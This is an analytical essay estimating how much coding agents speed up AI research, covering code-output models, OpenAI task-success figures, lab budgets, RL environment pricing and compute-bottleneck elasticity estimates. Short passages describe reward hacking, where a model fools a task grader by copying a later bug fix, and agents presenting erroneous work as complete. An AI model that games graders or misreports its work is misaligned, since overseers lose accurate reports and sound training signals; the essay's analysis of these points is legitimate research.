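All of this treats every line of code as equal. Agents probably help most with low-stakes code, such as a script for a single plot, and least with high-stakes code, such as changes to a large training run, where a subtle mistake could waste a lot of compute. Kwa's second model treats the two kinds of code as separate, complementary inputs, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. It assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, and still uses a Cobb-Douglas function to combine code with everything else.

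A researcher who used to split coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code would have to write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast to produce eight times as many lines in total. They would then spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, but it would make up almost three-quarters of the lines. The value of their code would rise 6.2-fold, less than the line count. Uplift is the square root of the increase in value, or about 2.5. When Kwa varies the original share of time spent on low-stakes code from 90% down to 30%, uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

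Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did, and this model contains an error. Its formula for how researchers split their coding time is consistent with its formula for the value of the resulting code only when the original split was even. Weighting the value formula to match gives an uplift of 2.76 at a low-stakes share of 90% and 2.40 at a share of 30%. The range barely changes, but uplift now rises with the low-stakes share instead of falling, which is more intuitive because agents speed up routine code most. Either way, the model supports Kwa's main claim that uplift from coding agents exceeds 2, provided that the eightfold count measures real code.

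### Reasons the true figure may be lower

Kwa lists three plausible ways in which uplift could fall below 2 despite an eightfold increase in lines of code. The easiest to quantify is that AI writes wordier code. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial added 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central figure "sketchy". Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

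Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Agents already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Output then more than tripled in six months, though by his account the newer models were not much wordier than the ones they replaced. But he concedes that people who produce code very fast no longer have time to read it, so it could bloat further even if the models get no wordier.

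Some of the new code may also go into Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely redoing a project's statistical method for one sanity check. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) discusses how such tasks can push uplift on new tasks far above uplift in value. The CES function already accounts for some of this, because each extra unit of code adds less than the one before.

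People's choices also imply a minimum value for such code. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to write by hand but takes one hour with an agent. Someone who sensibly chooses to build it must value it at least as much as an hour of hand-written core code. Code that would take an hour to write by hand is then worth at least 4% as much as an hour of core code, which is a low minimum. If half of the eightfold output were worth 10% as much as ordinary code, the real increase would be 4.4-fold and uplift would again be about 2.1.

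The floor does not hold if people choose badly how to spend their time, which is Kwa's third worry. Writing code with agents can be more fun than the rest of the job, and the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them. The engineer in the earlier example reaches an eightfold code output by coding five times as fast and spending four-fifths of the week on it instead of half, which leaves time for only 40% as much of everything else. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, their uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.8, whereas the code count alone would suggest 2.8. If they had kept coding to half the week, they would have produced only five times the code but achieved an uplift of 2.2. Kwa expects this distortion to grow as coding gets faster, whereas the effect of wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

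Anthropic publishes the mean for everyone who merged code in the previous twelve months, which a few very heavy users can pull up. If the largest gains went to people who build products, the mean overstates how much research sped up. Kwa thinks changes in who counts as a contributor are unlikely to matter much.

Two other considerations raise the estimate. First, the calculation counts only the speedup in coding. If agents also speed up the rest of the job by a factor of 1.3, the simple formula gives 3.2 instead of 2.8. Second, the eightfold figure is an average over a quarter in which output was rising quickly. Kwa's rough extrapolation puts the figure for the end of the quarter above tenfold.

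Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial. Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa has drawn too much from a single metric. He points out that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold. That would make uplift about 1.6.

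The central disagreement is over whether half of the new code is padding or waste. Uplift is the square root of code output here, so it falls below 2 only if the real increase is less than fourfold. Moderate discounts could be enough, because they multiply. If the code were 1.5 times as wordy and a further third were lost to marginal projects, the real increase would be 3.6-fold. Uplift near 2 from coding alone is therefore about as defensible as Kwa's 2.5. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by having people grade a random sample of its merged code.

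OpenAI asked its research staff a question that doesn't depend on counting code: what would they give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to OpenAI. The sample was 101 people, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If a team with the agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without them, the agents are worth as much as multiplying headcount by 1.67. Extra headcount is worth less than extra speed, so researcher uplift by this measure would be below 1.67. The 40% figure may understate the agents' value, however, because people may have been reluctant to give up colleagues, and because losing 40% of a team for three months would disrupt work in ways that a permanently smaller team would avoid.

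Answers to another of OpenAI's questions suggest a higher value. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Taken literally, this makes the agents worth more than one extra engineer for each researcher. The two answers may be compatible, since an assistant who needs briefing may be worth much less than an established teammate, but such figures depend heavily on the alternative researchers have in mind.

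### Which tasks stay slow

Dividing a researcher's job into "coding" and "everything else" is crude. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer division, modelled on O*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. O*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to help. Its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything that people at an AI lab do. Epoch AI lists more than 60 tasks in six categories:

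- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing experiments and systems
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests and hardware
- analysing results
- communicating them

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, an agent does large chunks of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, the agent completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the result. The ratings are the subjective judgements of a few researchers, and Epoch AI presents the list of tasks as a first attempt. The list usefully splits any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times. However, it would miss progress made in ways that look nothing like human research, and some of its tasks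 may disappear rather than be automated. For example, agents may not need to write each other memos.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these categories in September 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and had grown further by August. Technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown noticeably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That small fraction is limited evidence that agents do little planning, because planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a line of research takes a few sentences, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines.

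Success rates are more informative. In its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's headline figures with other figures from the same update, as reported by iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

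| Type of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Some of the lowest rates at OpenAI are for engineering, while agents do better at watching a run or answering a colleague's question. This differs from the usual picture, in which agents have sped up coding but nothing else. Two years earlier, AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Watching runs and answering questions take up part of the non-coding half of the week in Kwa's model, so his assumption that agents give no help outside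 coding looks too pessimistic, at least if Anthropic resembles OpenAI. But some of the engineering that matters most for better training methods, such as building RL environments, seems to have sped up much less than ordinary coding.

An agent's success rate differs from the speed-up it gives a researcher, and a hypothetical example shows roughly how the two are related. A task takes three hours by hand, or half an hour to delegate and check. If the agent fails, the researcher then does the whole task by hand, for a total of three and a half hours.

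| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

Real gains could be larger, because failed attempts often leave something usable and the researcher can do other work while the agent runs. They could also be smaller if mistakes get past the check. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researchers found errors in work that agents had presented as complete, and that some of these errors took substantial effort to correct.

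The success rate may also have risen since March partly because people learned what to delegate. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed over the period, according to both Infobae and iXBT. If researchers stopped giving agents the kinds of tasks that agents usually failed, the success rate would have risen even without better models. If researchers instead gave agents harder tasks, the models improved by more than the success rate indicates.

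Agents are still far from reliable enough to use without checking their work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests. On METR's benchmark of self-contained tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Naam takes the gap as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research. But 80% is an arbitrary threshold for uplift. Agents that fail half the time still save hours when their work is quick to check, though they save much less when a researcher has to redo the analysis to verify it.

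As some tasks speed up, the slow ones take up more of the week. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The example below illustrates this for one week, using invented hours and speed-ups and a fixed mix of work.

| Work | Hours without AI | Speed-up | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experiment code | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
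| RL environments and serving code | 6 | 1.25 | 4.8 |
| Monitoring runs | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Planning, judging results, meetings | 16 | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| Total | 40 | 1.95 | 20.5 |

Planning, judging results and meetings have grown from 40% of the old week to 65% of the new one. If ordinary experiment code took no time to produce, uplift would now rise only from 1.95 to 2.1, whereas doubling the speed of planning, judgement and meetings would raise it to 2.9. Researchers at OpenAI still rate agents as weak in much of this work, particularly research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar. Further gains in coding speed alone will therefore add less and less to researcher uplift, unless researchers find ways to replace thinking with coding, for instance by running ten small experiments instead of working out which one to run. That strategy uses more experiment compute, which coding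 agents do not supply.

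## What labs spend on staff, experiments, training runs and data

Researchers need chips to test ideas on and data to train with, so making researchers faster helps only as far as the supply of chips and data allows. A lab's spending on each input gives a first idea of how much that input matters. No frontier lab publishes a research budget divided into pay, experiments, final training runs and data, but Anthropic's 2026 securities filing has enough detail to reconstruct one roughly. Compute probably takes about two-thirds of the budget, and most of that probably goes to work other than final training runs.

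### Anthropic's research bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use of its models, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them between experiments and final training runs.

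Anthropic's spending on pay has to be inferred from its other figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so costs came to $16.98 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts sales, marketing and partner fees at $3.2 billion. Subtracting that and the compute bill leaves $4.8 billion, or up to $5.5 billion if the sales figure includes compute for free access. The remainder has to cover pay for everyone outside sales, plus data, offices, lawyers and donations. Even if all of it had gone to researchers, Anthropic would have spent less on them than on their chips.

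Third-quarter figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, can be used to check stock pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but its adjusted margin, which leaves out stock pay and non-cash donations, was a positive 15%. The gap between the operating loss and the adjusted profit is about $3.1 billion. Donation matching accounts for about $2 billion of that, so stock pay was at most about $1.1 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months, which implies a staff of about 5,300. Stock pay for the quarter was therefore at most roughly $200,000 per employee, compared with more than $1.8 million per employee for compute for all purposes.

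Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to report pay separately. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts. "Research compute" here combines experiments and final training runs.

| Cost | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $38 million | $9 million |
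| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Staff as a share of staff plus research compute | 25% | 28% |

The staff figures include people who do no research, so the true shares are somewhat lower. Neither company works at the frontier, and wages and chip prices in China differ from those in California. But the pattern isn't unique to China. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told an interviewer that his team's compute costs far more than its employees, according to R&D World.

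OpenAI's known totals are larger but less detailed, and none of them separates out pay. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which show costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A January analysis for Epoch AI by Barber and Denain cites a projection of about $19 billion for 2026. That may already be too low, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

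### Experiments and final runs

The best-known estimate of how a lab divides its research compute is now two years out of date. Epoch AI found that the final training runs for models OpenAI released from about spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost only about a tenth of the company's estimated $5 billion in research compute spending for 2024. Both amounts are rough. The $5 billion comes from figures that investors saw before the year ended. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. The low ends of its ranges (40,000 chips for 90 days at $1.50 an hour) give $130 million, and the high ends (100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 an hour) give $1.2 billion.

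Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

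MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes experiments for those models. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what already works instead of discovering all of it themselves. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

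The rest of the money paid for experiments, for generating synthetic data (training text written by models) and for training models that the companies never released. A final run's share of spending on chips can understate its share of operations, because experiments crash, wait in queues and leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does. If the rest of the spending bought half as many operations per dollar, a final run with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations.

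Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it split its research compute between final training runs and other work in 2026, but Denain and Wu's method allows a rough estimate. They divide the number of operations in a run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price. If chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2.25 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $250 million. Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 would have covered more than 20 such runs. Final runs therefore took a minority of its research compute too, unless it trained many models of that size or a few far larger ones.

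The next table combines these figures, assuming that final runs took between 10% and 23% of Anthropic's research compute, as at the other three companies. It also assumes that data cost $0.5 billion, half of the $1 billion a year that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on RL environments. The table counts half of the remaining $4.3 billion in other costs as research and engineering pay, but that share is a guess.

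| Input | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering pay | $2.2 billion | 25% |
| Data | $0.5 billion | 6% |
| Final training runs | $0.6–1.3 billion | 7–16% |
| Experiments and other research compute | $4.6–5.3 billion | 53–62% |

### From share of cost to contribution

Economists treat an input's share of cost as evidence of how much it contributes to output, because a firm that spends sensibly will shift money to whichever input adds more output per extra dollar, until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. Suppose a lab has reached that balance and spends $3 million on researchers and $7 million on compute for experiments. Then 1% more research labour costs $30,000 and 1% more compute costs $70,000, so the extra compute adds 7/3 times as much output as the extra labour. If raising both by 1% raises output by 1%, the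 extra labour contributes 0.3% and the extra compute 0.7%.

These are the weights in the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a × C^(1−a). If w is the price of labour and r the price of compute, the lab has balanced its spending when

a × Y / (wL) = (1 − a) × Y / (rC)

which rearranges to a = wL / (wL + rC), labour's share of the total cost.

Anthropic's $2.2 billion of research pay and about $5 billion of experiment compute give a labour weight of 0.30. If the whole $4.3 billion had been research pay, the weight would be 0.46. Redwood Research's preferred weight of 0.55 is higher than both. The choice of weight affects the main estimate, because a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a research speed-up of 1.8 at a weight of 0.55, 1.6 at 0.46 and 1.4 at 0.30.

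The reasoning works only if the lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the price in its accounts, and labs can't buy chips that way. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than its compute could serve, and it buys most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Chip makers can't quickly make up a shortage. World spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that sharply speeding up compute production would take dramatic economic changes. Labs also have a reason to order cautiously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating demand growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

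A chip that Anthropic keeps for research may therefore be worth much more to the company than it costs. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute spent on paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. The next dollar would have brought in less, since the most eager customers were already buying. But if a chip moved from research to customers would still have earned three times its cost, Anthropic would be valuing it at three times its cost or more by keeping it in research. At three times cost, experiment compute would be worth $15 billion instead of $5 billion, and labour's weight would drop from 0.30 to 0.13.

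Talent is also scarce, which could push the estimate in either direction. If a lab would hire ten more people as good as its best researcher but can't find them at any salary, it gets more value from such people than it pays them. But some of what it pays may only stop staff from leaving for a rival. That keeps research going, but an extra researcher wouldn't necessarily add as much value as the lab pays for current staff.

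Anthropic's own use of Claude is counted as compute, although agents do work that staff used to do. If agents accounted for $1 billion of the $5 billion spent on compute, counting that $1 billion as labour would raise the labour weight from 0.30 to 0.44.

Because it is growing so fast, the lab may never have reached the balance that the theory assumes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic ordered much of the capacity it used in early 2026 before mid-2025, when agents wrote far less of its code. Mint, citing the filing, reports that the average engineer's output in the third quarter of 2026 was 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times. The two figures may not use the same method, but neither payroll nor spending on chips grew nearly that much in three months.

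A cost share also describes only the effect of small changes, while the effect of large ones depends on the elasticity of substitution as well. With these reservations, the accounts support a labour weight of 0.3 to 0.45 rather than 0.55, and the shortage of chips is a reason to use a lower weight.

### How labs buy and build data

Data is a small share of the budget, but it differs from both labour and compute. Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at frontier labs, smaller new labs and start-ups that sell RL environments. The sellers have an interest in describing their product as a bottleneck, but they and the buyers gave similar accounts of prices and problems.

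An RL environment has two parts, usually made by different people. Engineers build the setting in which the model acts, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. The other part is the task, such as turning a table of raw sales figures into a summary of revenue by region, with a grader that compares the model's answer with a correct one. Writing good tasks takes someone who knows the field and has used current models enough to know where they fail. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks. In coding, a setting often has just one task, because it is cheap to take an existing software project at a point when its tests fail and ask the model to make them pass.

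Labs use the results mainly for reinforcement learning, but they can also collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. One founder thought labs behind the frontier lean towards imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

Specialised start-ups sell environments, and so do older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mostly text written or labelled by people. The older companies' main advantage is a large pool of experts they can assign to a project quickly. Labs also build environments themselves, which saves the seller's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. The table below lists typical prices. Barber and Denain took the cost of copying a website from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and the other figures from their interviewees.

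| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a lab | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

A lab pays for the compute to train on a task as well as for the task itself. Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. A lab that buys a task for $200 therefore spends twelve times as much on compute for it, and wastes most of that money if the task is faulty. Data's 6% share of the budget is a poor measure of how much damage bad data would do.

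A common fault in training tasks is a grader that the model can fool, which is known as reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the project and copy the fix. Interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that it takes many rounds of checking. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. The usual training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Buyers typically want at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed, or at least one in 64 or 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Labs therefore have to keep buying harder tasks as their models improve.

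According to the interviewees, finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work limits supply as the number of tasks grows. The $0.5 billion for data in the budget table could easily be too low, since Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions. Doubling it would raise data's share to about 11%.

### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

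Studies of algorithmic progress usually record a model's training compute, capability and release date. When a lab reaches the same capability with less compute, these facts don't show whether it invented a better training method or bought better training data.

Data could explain a lot of the recorded gain. Labs used to train on largely unfiltered web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic and aimed at the skills they want. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Similarly, when a lab spends research compute on generating data, its final training run can look more efficient than the whole project was.

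Epoch AI also points out that capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that help only at larger scale. But it isn't sure that data can explain the whole gain. Some studies that try to exclude imitation and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

Counting better data as algorithmic progress makes sense for forecasting, because a lab with better data needs less compute. But it makes agents' contribution harder to measure, because a lab that doubles its data budget will probably show faster algorithmic progress even if its researchers work no faster.

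### Where agents speed up data work

Copying a website, preparing a software project and filtering text are all programming jobs, so agents should make them cheaper, but the results so far are mixed. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that the market is full of AI-written copies of websites that are too buggy to train on. According to OpenAI's November 2026 figures, its agents completed only 29% of environment-building tasks without human help.

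Agents help less with the expert's part. They don't recruit specialists, and they have made supervision harder in one way, because managers must now check that contractors aren't submitting a language model's answers as their own. Testing whether a task is too hard requires running a model on it dozens of times, and writing the script faster doesn't reduce the compute this takes. But agents can supply raw material, since companies such as Cursor can turn records of how people use their coding tools into new training tasks.

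Agents save a lab a larger share of its spending when building the setting makes up more of the total cost. Suppose they cut the cost of building a setting to a third and leave the cost of tasks unchanged. If a copy of Slack costs $300,000 to build and has 200 tasks at $1,000 each, the total would fall from $500,000 to $300,000, a saving of 40%. For a website that costs $20,000 to build, with the same number of tasks at the same price, the total would fall from $220,000 to about $207,000, a saving of about 6%.

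If better data accounts for much of the measured progress, slow data work also limits the research speed-up. Suppose half of algorithmic progress comes from better data and half from better methods. If agents make methods improve 1.8 times as fast but data only 1.2 times as fast, the research speed-up is 1.5.

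## How far experiment compute holds back faster researchers

Labs can rarely tell whether a new training method works without testing it, and faster coding does not give them more chips for the tests. This leads to the objection that, past some point, faster researchers only add to the number of experiments waiting for chips.

Suppose a lab's chips can finish 100 trial runs a week, but its staff used to prepare only 80. If faster coding lets them prepare the other 20, the lab completes 25% more runs. If coding speed then doubles, the lab still finishes 100 runs, and any further gain has to come from choosing better runs or learning more from each. Even when chips are available, researchers have to wait for each run to finish. By Amdahl's law, if an idea takes as long to run as to code, instant coding would only make the cycle twice as fast.

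### How low the ceiling might be

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) restates the compute bottleneck objection using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, then argues against it. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, fixed compute limits output to (1 − a)^(1/ρ). Critics at Epoch AI had pointed to Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would cap algorithmic progress at roughly six times its present speed, however many researchers a lab had and however fast they thought.

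The table shows the function's results with equal weights and fixed compute, for a researcher uplift of 2.83 (the simple estimate from Anthropic's code output) and for 900 times as much labour.

| σ | ρ | Uplift of 2.83 | Labour ×900 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.48 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.57 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.59 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.64 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1.66 | 17 | 1,024 |
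| 1 | 0 | 1.68 | 30 | none |

At today's uplift of 2.83, the rows differ by little more than a tenth. The fixed supply of chips already holds research back considerably in every row, as that uplift yields at most 1.68, but this is due to compute's weight in research rather than the ceiling. The ceiling would matter now only if σ were well below 0.5. At 0.25, the same uplift would yield 1.24.

### What researchers expected from 900 times the labour

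Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed. The copies would run on extra chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated how long a given amount of progress would then take. They also guessed how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if nobody made mistakes, if people designed experiments better, or if they used smaller runs wherever possible.

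| Researcher | Normal time → time with 900× labour | Implied speed-up | No bugs | Better design | Smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2; 30 years → 10 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 5 years → 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3; 10 years → 3–4 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster |
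| 5 | 3 years → 1; 10 years → 1–2 | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

Forethought summarises the five researchers' answers as progress 2 to 20 times as fast, although the first researcher's three-year figure works out to only 1.5 times. Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that runs were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously.

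Taken at face value, the interview estimates of a 2- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour imply a labour weight of 0.10 to 0.44 under Cobb-Douglas, below Redwood Research's preferred 0.55. But extra copies add less than extra thinking speed, because copies duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If the copies added nothing, the same estimates would imply a weight of 0.20 to 0.88. The interviews don't support a much narrower range.

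The choice of interviewees is also a reason for caution. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional contacts and think the five best represent people who expect rapid progress. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. The fifth researcher's gains from fewer bugs, better design, smaller runs and better allocation of resources multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet this researcher expected progress to run 3 to 10 times as fast. The remainder would have to come from better ideas, better data or more work that needs few chips.

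According to the interviews, faster coding would let a lab run many more small experiments, because these take mostly coding time. It would help less with large experiments, partly because researchers fix most bugs at small scale first. The value of the extra small experiments depends on whether their results carry over to large models, and sometimes they don't. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have abandoned it.

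### Estimating σ from what labs bought

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research from data on the labs themselves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they write the speed at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is labour and θ is a scaling constant. F is a CES function. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way.

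Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can do all the research and that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they think possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and growth explodes only when φ alone exceeds 1. A constant team of humans could then have set off the explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

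To estimate it, they assume that labs buy the cheapest combination of staff and chips for whatever amount of research they want to do. The best ratio of compute to staff then follows

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2.58, compute per researcher should rise about 380-fold. If σ is 0.5, it should rise only about threefold, because extra chips are of little use without extra people.

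The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each lab probably used.

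Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. One uses raw research compute as the input. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials close in size to the lab's largest training runs:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller than the final run a trial can be while still letting researchers extrapolate reliably. If trials a thousandth the size of the final run are enough, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms don't raise E, because they increase what can be done with the compute for trials and for the final run by the same proportion.

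The table gives the main estimates and the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
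| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The estimates disagree because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment at 1% of the largest run's size then costs ten times as much as before. Over the same years, labs shifted spending from staff to compute. Since the price of raw compute was falling, this shift suggests that labs were using it to replace labour, which would make the two substitutes. But the price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and the growing share spent on them suggests that labs could not easily use labour instead, which would make experiments and labour complements.

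With an uplift of 2.83 and equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between the two gives a research speed-up of 1.8 times. A σ of zero gives no speed-up, which is hard to reconcile with labs still competing to hire researchers.

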